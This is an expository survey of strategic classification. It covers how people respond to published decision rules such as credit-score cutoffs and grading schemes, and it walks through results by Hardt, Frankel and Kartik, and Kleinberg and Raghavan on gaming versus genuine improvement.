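# Published decision rules that encourage people to improve: strategic classification and its main results

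## What happens when people can see the rule that judges them?

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules that people can learn about and respond to. The field lies between machine learning and economics. Its standard examples are banks that accept or reject borrowers by credit score, universities that admit students partly on test results, and employers that screen applicants by their qualifications. Anyone who knows roughly how such a rule works has a reason to act on that knowledge before applying. A borrower may pay off a credit card, or open another one because the scoring formula happens to reward it. A student may study harder, or move to a school where the same marks give a higher class rank.

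Responses like these cause trouble for ordinary statistical prediction, which relies on future applicants resembling past ones. A lender builds its rule from the records of past borrowers, most of whom were not trying to satisfy that rule. Once the lender publishes it, applicants respond to it, and their records change as a result. This isn't necessarily bad for the lender. Paying off a card probably makes a borrower safer, while opening one probably doesn't, and much of the field is about choosing rules that encourage more responses like paying off a card and fewer like opening one.

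### The order of play

The *decision maker* is the lender, school, employer or agency that sets the rule, and an *individual* is a person subject to it. *Features* are the recorded attributes the rule uses, such as a test score or a level of debt. The *outcome* is what the decision maker cares about but cannot see in advance, such as whether a borrower will repay. A *policy* assigns each set of features a probability of a positive decision. The simplest policy is a *threshold rule*, which accepts everyone whose score reaches a cutoff and rejects the rest.

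Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, a survey of the field, sets out the interaction in five steps:

1. Each individual starts with some set of features, which the decision maker does not see.
2. The decision maker commits to a policy and publishes it.
3. Individuals read the policy and know their own features.
4. Each individual chooses which features to present, and pays for any change.
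5. The decision maker sees only the new features and applies the policy to them.

Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a move and the other side sees it before responding. Because the decision maker cannot change the cutoff after seeing how people respond, it has to anticipate their responses when it chooses its policy.

A *cost function* c(x, z) gives the price of moving from features x to features z, in money, time or trouble. Write π(z) for the probability that the policy accepts someone with features z, and let acceptance be worth 1. The *best response* of an individual who starts at x is then

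best response to π from x = the z that makes π(z) − c(x, z) as large as possible.

This is benefit minus cost, in the form that *Optimal Decision Making Under Strategic Behavior* (Tsirtsis, Tabibian and colleagues, 2019) uses for lending. If keeping the same features has no cost, someone the policy is certain to accept has no reason to change them. Someone rejected by a threshold rule looks for the lowest-cost features that would get them accepted, and adopts them if the cost is below 1. Under a policy with intermediate probabilities, people will also change their features for partial gains. Going from a 30% to a 70% chance of acceptance, for example, is worth a cost of up to 0.4.

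Tsirtsis and colleagues define the decision maker's payoff, or *utility*, as an average over the whole population after everyone has responded. Each accepted person contributes their repayment probability minus a constant γ, and each rejected person contributes zero. The constant is the cost of making a loan, measured in repaid loans. If γ is 0.8, the lender breaks even when eight in ten borrowers repay.

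### A cutoff of 600

Suppose a lender publishes a credit score cutoff of 600. Acceptance is worth 1 to every applicant, and each extra point costs 0.05. An applicant at 590 can reach the cutoff at a cost of 0.50, so they raise their score. For an applicant at 579, the cost would be 1.05, which is more than acceptance is worth, so they stay put and are rejected. Everyone from 580 to 599 therefore moves up to 600, and nobody goes higher because further points would add to the cost without adding any benefit.

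The applicant at exactly 580 is indifferent, because moving has a cost of 1 and a gain of 1. Papers settle such ties by convention. Tsirtsis and colleagues assume that an indifferent person moves to the features with the better repayment odds, and the example does the same. Other papers assume that the person stays put, which would change the range to 581–599 but make no other important difference.

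*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) proves that a version of this pattern also holds when a score is a weighted sum of several features and each feature takes its own fixed amount of effort per unit to change. The people who move are exactly those within reach of the cutoff, and they move just far enough to meet it. Under the best-response formula, they put all their effort into the single feature that raises the score most per unit of effort, whether that means real improvement or gaming the score.

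Suppose that before anyone responded to the rule, 70% of people with a score of 580 would repay a loan, and that this share rose by half a percentage point with each point of score, reaching 80% at 600. If γ is 0.8, a cutoff of 600 is optimal for a population that cannot react, because the lender accepts everyone who at least covers the cost of the loan. Suppose also that there are five applicants at each score from 580 to 599, a hundred in all. After the lender publishes the cutoff, all hundred present a score of 600 and get loans.

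If the extra points change nothing about their finances, the applicants repay at their old rates, and about 75 of the hundred loans are repaid. The lender needs 80 to cover its costs, so it loses the equivalent of five repaid loans. If the extra points raise the odds of repayment by as much as the old data would predict, 80 are repaid and the lender breaks even. At a slightly higher cutoff, it would make a small profit on the people who moved up. If the odds rise by half as much, about 77 are repaid. In all three cases, the applicants make the same calculation, with a total cost of 52.5 units and a total benefit of 100, and the lender sees the same cluster of applications at exactly 600 with a gap just below. Whether the response hurts the lender depends on whether the extra points make repayment likelier, which is not part of the applicants' calculation.

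### Gaming and improvement

*Gaming* means changing features without changing the outcome they are meant to predict. *Improvement* means changing features in a way that also makes the good outcome more likely. Gaming need not involve lying or breaking any rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the number of books in a child's home, which correlates strongly with success at school. If a school used that number for admissions, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The count would be accurate, but the child would be no better prepared.

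Tsirtsis and colleagues illustrate improvement with a car insurer that bases its prices on speeding tickets. A driver who slows down to get a lower premium is still a safer driver. A law firm that favours applicants with internships may get employees who learned something as interns.

These cases differ in whether the feature causes the outcome. Changing a *causal feature* changes the outcome, while a proxy is only correlated with the outcome in the data. Podimata notes that many papers therefore divide features into causal ones, which an individual can change only by improving, and proxies, which an individual can change only by gaming. Real features can be harder to classify. A credit score summarizes many things, and twenty extra points may come from paying down debt or from opening accounts in the right order. An internship may teach a great deal or just fill a line on a CV. Knowing that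 a feature predicts repayment is not enough for a lender to predict what will happen when people try to raise it.

Most of the early papers treated every response as gaming. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with a 2019 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, in which people can genuinely improve. It expresses the difference as two measures of error. The older measure compares the decision, made on the person's new features, with the outcome they would have had at the start. The new measure compares the same decision with a new outcome, drawn using the probabilities that match the new features. If a borrower raises their credit score from 585 to 600, the older measure still uses a 585 borrower's chance of repaying, while the new one uses a 600 borrower's.

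### What the standard model takes for granted

The lending example went smoothly because it rested on four assumptions, which most of the literature shares and which experiments can test.

- Individuals know the policy exactly. Podimata calls this "far from the truth" in practice and traces it to the Stackelberg framework, where the leader announces its move at the outset. Some newer models drop it. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), individuals cannot see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones.
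- Individuals respond optimally. Nobody in the example miscounts, gives up at 595 or overshoots to 620 to be on the safe side.
- The decision maker knows what changes cost, and the cost function is the same for everybody. The only thing it lacks is each person's starting point. Many papers measure cost by distance, so that twenty points cost twice as much as ten. Others give every set of features a price of its own and charge the difference, as when a household goes from 50 books to 100 and pays for the extra 50.
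- The link between features and outcome either breaks completely or holds completely. In the gaming models people keep the outcome they started with, so for everyone who moves, the new features are misleading. In the improvement models a person who reaches 600 repays at the rate of those who were there all along.

The results depend most on the fourth assumption. Tsirtsis and colleagues assume that the link between features and outcomes holds after people respond. They say they do this for simplicity, and that the link may change if the features are not causal. They also point out that the lender may need a new statistical model even if the link holds. The old model was the best fit to the old spread of applicants. Once people bunch at certain scores, a different model may fit better, even though each score still corresponds to the same chance of repayment.

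The assumption that everyone faces the same costs is the easiest of the four to doubt. Someone with savings can raise a score by twenty points more easily than someone without, and a tutor takes up a smaller share of a rich family's income. When costs differ, a cutoff sorts people partly by what they can afford, which can help or harm the decision maker depending on who finds it easier to change.

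### Where the model came from

Goodhart's law is one of the ideas behind the field. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. If a central bank bases policy on a relationship in past data, people have reason to act differently, and the relationship fails. Goodhart later applied the point to machine learning and consumer credit scores. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who publishes a prediction formula and people who raise their predicted values at a known cost. The more weight the formula gives a feature, the more people gain by manipulating it, so they most distort the features that were the best predictors in the old data.

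*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) applies a similar calculation to the job market, with a more hopeful result. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant is, but can see fixed attributes such as age and alterable ones such as education, which Spence calls signals. Applicants choose their signals to maximise the wage minus the cost of signalling, which is the best-response formula again. In Spence's worked example, workers in one group are worth 1 to the employer and those in the other are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers one half. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else, so workers get either no education or exactly y*, just as loan applicants land exactly on 600. The less productive workers get none if y* is above 1, because the education would cost them more than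 the wage gain of 1. The more productive workers get y* if it is below 2, because at half the cost per unit they still come out ahead.

Any cutoff between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly. Education in this example makes nobody more productive, so by the definitions above, all of it is gaming. The rule still works because education costs more for the people the employer wants to keep out. It is also wasteful, since raising y* from 1.1 to 1.9 nearly doubles what the productive workers spend without improving the sorting. Spence suggested that the same analysis would apply to loans and consumer credit.

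A second line of economic research dealt with people who divide their effort among several tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, took up the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Such pay may make teachers work harder, but it may also draw them away from teaching curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests do not measure. In their model, the case for rewarding one task gets weaker as the other tasks competing for attention get harder to measure, and the best contract can be a fixed wage with no reward for results. Even a feature that reflects real improvement can therefore be a bad one for a published rule to reward, if people neglect something more valuable to raise it.

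The machine-learning side of the field began with spam filtering. Earlier models often assumed that every gain for the sender was a loss for the filter, or that both sides moved at once. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, objected that spammers want profit rather than damage, and that they can test messages against a filter that is already running. They therefore had the email provider commit to a filter first and the sender respond at a cost. In this model every response is gaming, since a reworded spam message is still spam.

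Hardt and colleagues extended this game from spammers to students and borrowers, and gave the field its name. Their two players are "Jury", who publishes a classifier, and "Contestant", who can change the features, at a cost, before Jury applies it. Both know the cost function. Jury's goal is to classify Contestant correctly by the original features, so improvement doesn't count. Hardt and colleagues saw publishing such a rule as an alternative to secrecy, which many credit scorers relied on. They thought secrecy was fragile because details leak, outsiders can work out a rule from its decisions, and the law sometimes requires disclosure. They asked how accurate a rule could stay when everyone can read it, and found that the answer depends heavily on the form of the cost function.

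## What is the best rule if every response is gaming?

Suppose that extra points on a credit score never change anyone's chance of repaying. The lender in the example can then fix its rule by publishing a cutoff of 620 instead of 600. Twenty points cost exactly 1, which is what a loan is worth to an applicant, so people who start at 600 or above can reach the cutoff without spending more than the loan is worth, and people who start lower can't. The lender approves the same people it would if nobody could respond, but applicants between 600 and 619 must now pay for points they didn't need before.

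Hardt and colleagues proved that, for a certain family of cost functions, no published rule can do better than a raised cutoff of this kind. In their model, Jury publishes the rule and Contestant responds to it. They define the *strategic maximum* as the highest accuracy Jury can achieve after Contestant responds.

### A threshold on the cost scale

The proof applies to *separable* cost functions, which have the form

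c(x, z) = max{0, c₂(z) − c₁(x)}.

One part of the cost depends only on where a person ends up, and the other only on where they start. In the simplest case, both parts are the same function g, which assigns a number to each set of features. The cost of a move is then the increase in g, as with the household's books, and moves that lower g are free. In the lending example, g is 0.05 times the credit score, and acceptance is worth 1.

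1. Take any rule, however complicated, and list all the features it accepts. Let p be the lowest price on that list.
2. Someone who starts at x can get accepted by moving to the cheapest features on the list. This costs p − g(x), or nothing if their own features are already worth p or more. They do it if the cost is at most 1, which means that g(x) is at least p − 1.
3. The rule therefore ends up accepting everyone whose original price is at least p − 1. Nothing else about the rule affects who gets in.
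4. A threshold rule that accepts all features with a price of p or more has the same lowest price, so it lets in the same people. Jury loses nothing by using it instead.
5. If Jury wants to accept everyone whose original price is at least s, it should publish a threshold of s + 1.

A score of 600 has a price of 30, so the lender should set its threshold at a price of 31, which corresponds to a score of 620. The increase in price always equals the value of acceptance. Hardt and colleagues write the two decisions as +1 and −1, so in their units the increase is 2. They also assume that indifferent people don't change their scores, which would make the right cutoff 619 in this example.

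In a related model from *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), people raise a single test score at a cost equal to the size of the increase. Here too, the decision maker never gains by setting a cutoff below the true dividing line between qualified and unqualified people.

With several features, the threshold applies to the total difficulty of obtaining them, so each feature counts by how hard it is to change, not by how well it predicts repayment. Suppose the lender also asks what the loan is for, and past borrowers who answered "home repairs" repaid more often. Anyone can give that answer, so once the lender publishes a rule that rewards it, every applicant will, and it will no longer help predict repayment. If the difficulty of obtaining people's features has little to do with whether they repay, even the strategic maximum will be low.

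### Learning the threshold from data

A real lender doesn't know exactly who is qualified, but it has records of past borrowers. With separable costs, it only needs those records to choose a single threshold. The algorithm of Hardt and colleagues tries each threshold that would make a difference to the people in the records, counts the mistakes that would remain after everyone responded, and keeps the threshold with the fewest mistakes.

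Under their guarantee, for any margin ε and failure probability δ, enough examples will give a rule within ε of the strategic maximum with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples needed doesn't depend on the number of features or how complicated the true pattern of repayment is. By their formula, about 400,000 examples are enough to be 95% sure of coming within ten percentage points of the maximum. That is a worst-case figure, and a search for a single number will usually need far fewer.

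The algorithm is fast even for patterns that no fast algorithm can learn from ordinary data. If two applicants would both gain by moving to the same accepted features, no rule can separate them, so Jury doesn't need to learn the fine distinctions that make the ordinary problem difficult.

This simplification fails without separable costs. Suppose each person can imitate only a few particular neighbours. Accepting one set of features then lets in all its neighbours, some qualified and some not, so Jury has to pick the best combination of these sets to accept. Hardt and colleagues showed how to build such a population from any instance of 3-SAT, a logic problem that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. In that population, Jury can do better than rejecting everyone only if the problem has a solution.

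Finding the best rule is therefore *NP-hard*, which means that no algorithm can solve every large instance quickly unless P equals NP, which is an open question. The problem is hard even if costs behave like ordinary distances and Jury knows the correct decision for every person. However, the proof only covers approximations whose error shrinks as the population grows, so a fast method might still get within, say, one percentage point of the best rule. Hardt and colleagues also showed that their algorithm works when the cost is the lowest of several separable costs, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of costs.

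"Strategic Classification" tests the method for separable costs on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending places. Half of the reviews were spam. The experiment used 15 features, each with a rough cost for changing it. Removing a web address had a high cost because the message loses its purpose, gaining followers also had a high cost, and adding words had almost none. The simulated spammers responded to somewhat different costs from the ones the algorithm assumed. The method's rule was more accurate than a support vector machine, a standard classifier that ignores gaming, even when the spammers could change little. A hybrid of the two often did better still. No actual spammers responded to either filter, so the experiment tests how well the method works when its assumed costs are wrong, but not whether people respond as the formula predicts.

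### Are separable costs realistic?

Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, object that separable costs always make it free to move between two points in at least one direction. If z has a higher price than x, moving from x to z costs something, but moving back costs nothing. Their example is a student who averages 80 in mathematics and 95 in literature, and another with the reverse. Under separable costs, at least one of them could get the other's marks without effort. In reality both would have to work for it, because people are good at different things.

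Sundaram and colleagues also measured how much the assumption of separable costs simplifies the problem. They adapted the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of rules is, to people who respond to the rule. More flexible families need more examples. With separable costs, the adapted dimension is at most 2, whatever family of rules the decision maker starts from. For linear rules on d features, with distance costs that are the same for everyone, it is at most d + 1, the same as the ordinary VC dimension, so gaming doesn't increase the amount of data a linear rule needs. But if the cost of a given change depends on who is making it, the dimension can be infinite even with two features, and there is then no guarantee that a limited number of examples is enough.

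Their results on computation are also mixed. Suppose some linear rule would sort everyone correctly after they respond. If people have the same distance costs and all value acceptance equally, a fast algorithm can find such a rule. If some people value acceptance much more than others, finding the linear rule with the fewest mistakes can be NP-hard.

Levanon and Rosenfeld took a more experimental approach in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021). Ordinary training, known as *empirical risk minimisation*, looks for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on past records. In their version, *strategic empirical risk minimisation*, the algorithm moves everyone in the records to their best response to each candidate rule before counting that rule's mistakes. This allows many kinds of cost function, including squared distance, which isn't separable.

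A small change in the rule can cause a large jump in an applicant's best response, which makes training difficult. If a lender raises its cutoff by one point, an applicant who would have raised their score by twenty points may decide not to change it at all. Most modern training methods make small adjustments and rely on calculating how each one affects the error. Levanon and Rosenfeld therefore replace the sharp step between rejection and acceptance with a smooth curve during training, so that the simulated responses change gradually.

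Levanon and Rosenfeld repeated the spam experiment with costs that mixed a linear part and squared distance. An ordinary classifier was right 81% of the time when users didn't respond to it and about 54% when they did, on data where guessing would score 50%. Their new method restored accuracy to about 80% once squared distance made up at least a fifth of the cost. The algorithm of Hardt and colleagues reached about 69% at best, and fell to 50% as the costs became less linear. Part of this gap exists because the new method was trained with the same cost function that the simulated users followed. The older algorithm can't use that function, so it had to assume linear costs.

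Podimata points out that the method has no theoretical guarantees and doubts that the smoothing suits real applications. Loan decisions, for example, are usually yes or no, and once people respond to a rule like that, the decision maker's error may not change smoothly.

### When the decision maker has the costs wrong

All of these methods require knowing how much changes cost. If a point in the lending example actually cost 0.04 instead of 0.05, applicants would raise their scores by up to 25 points, and a cutoff of 620 would let in everyone from 595 up. If a point cost 0.0625, they would add at most 16 points, and the same cutoff would turn away qualified people with scores from 600 to 603. Assuming a low cost to be safe doesn't solve the problem, because the lender would then set the cutoff too high.

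These errors are small, but with many features they can become very large. In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) studied a decision maker who must choose a linear rule once and can't revise it. They proved that for any two different sets of feature costs, there is a population in which a rule that is perfect under one set may do no better than chance under the other. That population is a worst case, but they also studied a much milder one, with two bell-shaped clusters of qualified and unqualified people, and found that the extra error could still climb towards one half as the number of features grew. Most of the danger comes from features with low costs. If changing a feature by one unit costs 0.01 and the decision maker thinks it costs 0.02, people can move 100 units instead of the expected 50.

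Their remedy is to list all the plausible costs and choose the rule whose worst result across the list is best. Their algorithm also penalises rules under which a small cost produces a large increase in score, which again moves weight towards features that are costly to change. The guarantee holds only if the true costs are on the list, and a longer list generally means a more cautious rule. Levanon and Rosenfeld had earlier tested the same idea on artificial data with two features. A rule based on a wrong estimate of the costs was 74% accurate, the worst-case rule was 91% accurate, and a rule based on the true costs was close to 100%.

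A decision maker that can change its rule repeatedly can instead learn from people's responses. Podimata's survey describes an algorithm called the Strategic Perceptron, which makes a limited number of mistakes without knowing the size of the costs in advance, if there is a clear gap between qualified and unqualified people. More recent work in the survey replaces costs with a graph that shows which features a person can reach from which others. Any family of rules that can be learned from ordinary data can also be learned in this setting. If the decision maker knows only that the true graph is one of N possibilities, the difficulty of learning grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of N, so learning with a thousand possible graphs is only about three times as hard as with ten.

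Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld accept that this works where a decision maker can experiment. They think it is a poor fit for financial regulation, where repeated changes are costly, or for a vaccination campaign that has to succeed in the short term.

### Giving manipulable data less weight

So far, gaming has been equally hard for everyone, which is why a higher cutoff can undo its effects. The lender knows that an applicant who just reaches 620 may have started as low as 600, but no lower. If some people are better at gaming than others, a score of 620 might belong to a good borrower who did nothing or a worse one who gamed their way up. The lender can't tell which, and no cutoff will recover that information.

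The economists Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, asked how much weight a decision maker should give to such a score. Instead of accepting or rejecting people, their decision maker gives each person an amount, such as a scholarship, and wants it to match their *natural score*, the one they would have had without any incentive to change it. The amount is β times the recorded score, plus a constant. People respond according to

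recorded score = natural score + m × β × gaming ability,

where m describes how easy the score is to manipulate in general. A larger β makes a higher score more valuable, so people manipulate more, and the score becomes less informative.

In their main numerical example, m is 1, and natural scores and gaming ability are unrelated and each have a variance of 1. With the best constant, the average squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴. The first term is the error from giving too little weight to real differences between people, and the second is the error from differences in gaming. The table compares four choices. Its last column gives the weight a statistician would recommend after studying the scores people presented in response to each rule.

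| Policy | Weight β | Average squared error | Weight that fits the new data best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trust the old data | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Refit until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Commit to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.74 |

A decision maker who trusts the old data does no better here than one who ignores the score. Refitting the rule to new data helps a great deal, and the weight settles at 0.68, where the rule best fits the behaviour it produces. But Frankel and Kartik proved that a lower weight is better, both here and in their model generally. Because the fit is already as good as possible at 0.68, a small reduction in the weight barely worsens it. The reduction also makes people manipulate less, and the resulting improvement in the data is larger than the loss of fit.

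Once people have responded to the weight of 0.59, their scores are informative enough that the best-fitting weight would be 0.74. If the decision maker switched to that weight without warning, the error on these people would fall from 0.29 to about 0.26. But the next group would expect the higher weight and manipulate more, and repeated refitting would lead back to a weight of 0.68 and an error of 0.32. To keep the benefit of the lower weight, the decision maker has to stay at 0.59 every time, even though this leaves useful information unused, and people have to believe that it will.

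Competition makes this harder. If a single bank gives credit data too little weight, it will make worse decisions than its rivals, and borrowers will keep manipulating their scores because the other banks still rely on them. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect competitive markets to end up near the refitted weight, and suggest that government intervention may be justified. A dominant search engine is in a better position because websites adapt to its ranking in particular.

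In a 2020 paper, the economist Ian Ball extended this kind of model to several features. As Frankel and Kartik describe it, Ball found that under certain conditions the best committed rule responds less to every feature than the refitted rule does. Ball focused mainly on a scoring agency that combines the features into one number for someone else, such as a lender, to use. The agency can commit to its weights, but the lender will still make whatever decision looks best after receiving the score. This gives lenders who couldn't commit by themselves part of the benefit of commitment. Frankel and Kartik similarly conclude that if borrowers can easily change how much of their credit limit they use, but not the length of their credit history, a credit score should shift weight from credit use to length of history.

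This advice holds only if responses have no value of their own. Frankel and Kartik note that their result could reverse if the decision maker wanted people to make an effort, as a school might want its applicants to study. The lender's cutoff of 620 depends on the same assumption. If the extra points reflected real improvement, a cutoff slightly above 600 could bring most of the hundred applicants between 580 and 599 up to the lender's standard. A cutoff of 620 is out of reach for all of them, and only people who already qualified raise their scores.

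Favouring features that are hard to change has a similar drawback. Length of credit history is hard to manipulate because a borrower can do little about it except wait. If a lender used only features like that, nobody could game its rule, but it would also give borrowers no reason to become better risks.

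## When can a rule reward real effort instead of gaming?

A teacher who grades students on a test and homework wants them to study, but they can also copy answers on the test or look up the homework online, and the teacher sees only the two marks. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) shows when a decision maker in this position can make useful effort the best choice for the people being evaluated.

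The education researcher Daniel Koretz lists seven ways teachers prepare pupils for high-stakes tests. Supporters of such tests want only three: working more effectively, teaching more and working harder. The other four, which range from shifting time between topics to cheating, can also raise marks.

### Hidden effort, visible features

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, an individual has a budget B of effort and divides it among m actions. The amount spent on action j is xⱼ, and the whole list (x₁, …, xₘ) is the *effort profile*. Effort turns into features according to

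Fᵢ = fᵢ(α₁ᵢx₁ + α₂ᵢx₂ + … + αₘᵢxₘ).

The number αⱼᵢ measures how much a unit of effort on action j contributes to feature i. The function fᵢ always rises but may flatten out, because the last few marks on a test can take more work than the first few. Several actions can raise the same feature, and one action can raise several features.

The decision maker sees the features but not the effort profile. It publishes a rule that turns features into a score, and the individual picks the profile with the highest score. Kleinberg and Raghavan consider only *monotone* rules, under which raising a feature never lowers the score and there is always at least one feature whose increase would raise it, so individuals use all their effort. A *linear* rule is a weighted sum of the features with nonnegative weights. A rule *induces* an effort profile if that profile is one of the individual's best responses,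 so ties are broken in the decision maker's favor.

In the lending example, gaining twenty extra points took the same effort however the applicant did it. Here the effort depends on the action, and the decision maker cares which action the applicant chooses. The fixed effort budget makes less difference than it seems. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that for any penalty per unit of effort, some budget leads to the same behaviour.

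Suppose a unit of studying adds 2 marks to both the test and the homework, while a unit of cheating adds 3 marks to one of them.

| One unit of effort spent on | Test | Homework | Grade with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Copying in the test | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Looking up the homework | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

Cheating is the quickest way to raise either mark, but studying raises both. With equal weights, the student therefore does best by only studying. This remains true as long as the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade. If it counted for 80%, copying in the test would add 2.4 to the grade per unit of effort, compared with 2 for studying, so the student would copy.

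If cheating instead adds 5 marks per unit of effort, then with equal weights it is worth 2.5 per unit, while studying is still worth 2. Changing the weights can't help, because one of the two pieces of work will always count for at least half. A more elaborate scheme, such as a bonus for doing well on both, can't help either. A student who would spend one unit on studying could get the same marks, 2 and 2, by spending 0.4 on copying and 0.4 on looking up homework, and use the remaining 0.2 to raise them further. The student is better off making this swap under any monotone scheme, so the teacher can't get the student to study at all. The same is true whenever cheating adds more than 4 marks per unit.

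The same reasoning applies to a review site that ranks restaurants. A restaurant can pay people to write good reviews, or pay them to check in at its address so that it looks busy. Better food brings in both more good reviews and more check-ins, so a ranking that balances the two gives the restaurant more reason to improve its food than a ranking based on either one alone.

### How easily can something else replace the good effort?

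Kleinberg and Raghavan measure how replaceable an action is by its *substitutability*, κⱼ. This is the least effort that would do everything one unit of action j does for the features:

κⱼ = the smallest possible y₁ + y₂ + … + yₘ,
where α₁ᵢy₁ + α₂ᵢy₂ + … + αₘᵢyₘ ≥ αⱼᵢ for every feature i, and no yₖ is negative.

This is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Its value, κ, is never above 1, since an action can always replace itself. For studying, κ is 1 when cheating adds 3 marks, because replacing one unit of studying would take at least 4/3 units of cheating. When cheating adds 5 marks, κ is 0.8.

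The main theorem is that if any monotone rule can induce an effort profile, some linear rule can too. For a profile that puts all effort into action j, such a rule exists exactly when κⱼ is 1. A fast algorithm checks this condition and finds suitable weights.

One direction of the proof generalises the swap in the classroom example. If κⱼ is below 1, the individual can replace any effort on action j with less total effort on other actions, without lowering any feature, and use the saved effort to increase the score. No best response to a monotone rule therefore includes action j.

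The other direction requires weights that work whenever κⱼ is 1. Every linear programme has a dual, a second programme with the same optimal value. The dual here assigns a value to each unit of each feature, making a unit of action j worth as much as possible while keeping a unit of any action worth at most 1. If κⱼ is 1, there must be values at which action j is worth exactly 1 and no other action is worth more. If each unit of effort always adds the same amount, those values can serve as the weights. Suppose studying adds 4 marks. When cheating adds 3, a value of 0.25 per mark makes studying worth 1 and cheating 0.75. When cheating adds 5, the value per mark can't exceed 0.2, so studying is worth at most 0.8.

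If features rise more slowly as effort increases, the decision maker must correct the weights by dividing each original weight by the rate at which its feature is still rising at the target profile. If extra effort raises the test mark half as fast as the homework mark at that point, the test needs twice the weight. This correction is enough because returns only diminish, so if no small shift of effort away from the target raises the score, no large one does.

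Whether any weights work therefore depends only on the exchange rates between actions. The size of the budget and the shape of these curves affect only which weights work.

The theorem also covers profiles that combine several actions. The test is whether any one-unit mixture of those actions has a replacement that takes less than one unit of effort. If none does, a linear rule can induce any split of effort among the actions. For example, a teacher who can get students to divide their time 90:10 between reading and solving problems can also get them to divide it equally.

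Holmstrom and Milgrom had already derived linear pay schemes in their work on contracts, but their result followed from workers' attitudes to risk, which this model does not include.

### Choosing the best effort profile

A decision maker may approve of several actions without having a single effort profile in mind. If it only wants to keep people from putting effort into other actions, it needs just one approved action with κ equal to 1, since it can direct all the effort there. But it may also want people to take a variety of actions, and some useful actions can be impossible to encourage together.

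Suppose a student can spend each unit of effort in one of three ways. Reading the textbook adds 3 marks to a quiz, practising problems adds 3 marks to an exam, and memorising old answers adds 2 marks to both. The student will read if the quiz counts for at least two thirds of the grade, practise problems if it counts for at most one third, and memorise if it counts for anything in between. The teacher therefore can't get the student to both read and practise. The student would do both only if they were equally valuable, which requires giving the quiz and the exam equal weight. Each would then add 1.5 marks to the grade per unit of effort, while memorising would add 2.

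Kleinberg and Raghavan asked how hard it is to find the best effort profile that a rule can induce when the decision maker rates profiles by a concave function, such as one that favours spreading effort across actions. A fast algorithm exists if some rule can induce all the approved actions together, or if there are few enough approved actions to check every combination.

In general, though, the problem is NP-hard. The proof takes any network of points and links and turns each point into a useful action and each link into an unwanted action that affects its two endpoints the way memorising affects reading and practising. A rule can induce a set of useful actions together only if no two of them are linked. Finding the largest such set is the maximum independent set problem, which is known to be NP-hard.

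Finding the best rule is similarly difficult. In the textbook example, counting only the quiz works, and so does counting only the exam, but averaging the two schemes leads to memorising. A decision maker who wants the rule that best fits past data, among all those that avoid unwanted effort, therefore can't just start with one good rule and adjust it gradually. If there is only one action to encourage, the suitable weights form a single convex region, which makes the search much easier.

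This model fits classroom grading better than bank lending. A teacher loses nothing by giving a high grade, but a lender who gives a high score may have to make a loan. The teacher can also give any grade on a scale, while many lenders only accept or reject. Kleinberg and Raghavan leave open which rules work when the decision must be yes or no.

They also assume that the decision maker knows which actions are valuable and how each one affects the features. Finding that out is a separate problem. Individuals must also know how effort affects the features and what the rule is. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) allows individuals to be unsure of the rule, of which features affect which others, or of both. It derives conditions under which they still put enough effort into the features the decision maker wants to improve. The individual's problem of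 choosing where to put effort becomes manageable when the uncertainty is only partial.

### One rule for different people

The theorem applies to one individual, or to a group in which everyone gets the same results from the same effort. Most teachers need one grading scheme for students who differ. In *Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms*, Alon, Dobson and colleagues (2020) found that linear rules are no longer enough when different types of students get different returns to effort.

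In their example, some students are good at cheating on homework and others at cheating on tests. For the homework cheats, a unit of studying adds 4 marks to the test and p marks to the homework, while a unit of cheating adds 9 marks to the homework. For the test cheats, the homework and test numbers are swapped. If the class contained only one group, the teacher could get them to study by counting only the work they can't cheat on. With both groups in the class, whether the teacher can get everyone to study depends on p.

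- If p is 6, simply adding the two marks works. Studying is worth 10 per unit and cheating 9.
- If p is 4, no weighted sum works. Shifting weight to the test deters the homework cheats but tempts the test cheats. Grading everyone on the lower of their two marks does work. A homework cheat who only studies gets 4 and 4, and any time spent cheating would lower the test mark.
- If p is 1, no monotone scheme works.

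The last case fails because each group can beat the other's honest scores by cheating. A homework cheat gets 1 for homework and 4 for the test by only studying, but 5 and 2 by cheating half the time. A test cheat who only studies gets 4 for homework and 1 for the test, which is worse than 5 and 2 on both. To keep the homework cheat honest, the teacher must therefore give "1 and 4" a better grade than "4 and 1". By the same argument, the teacher must give "4 and 1" the better grade to keep the test cheat honest.

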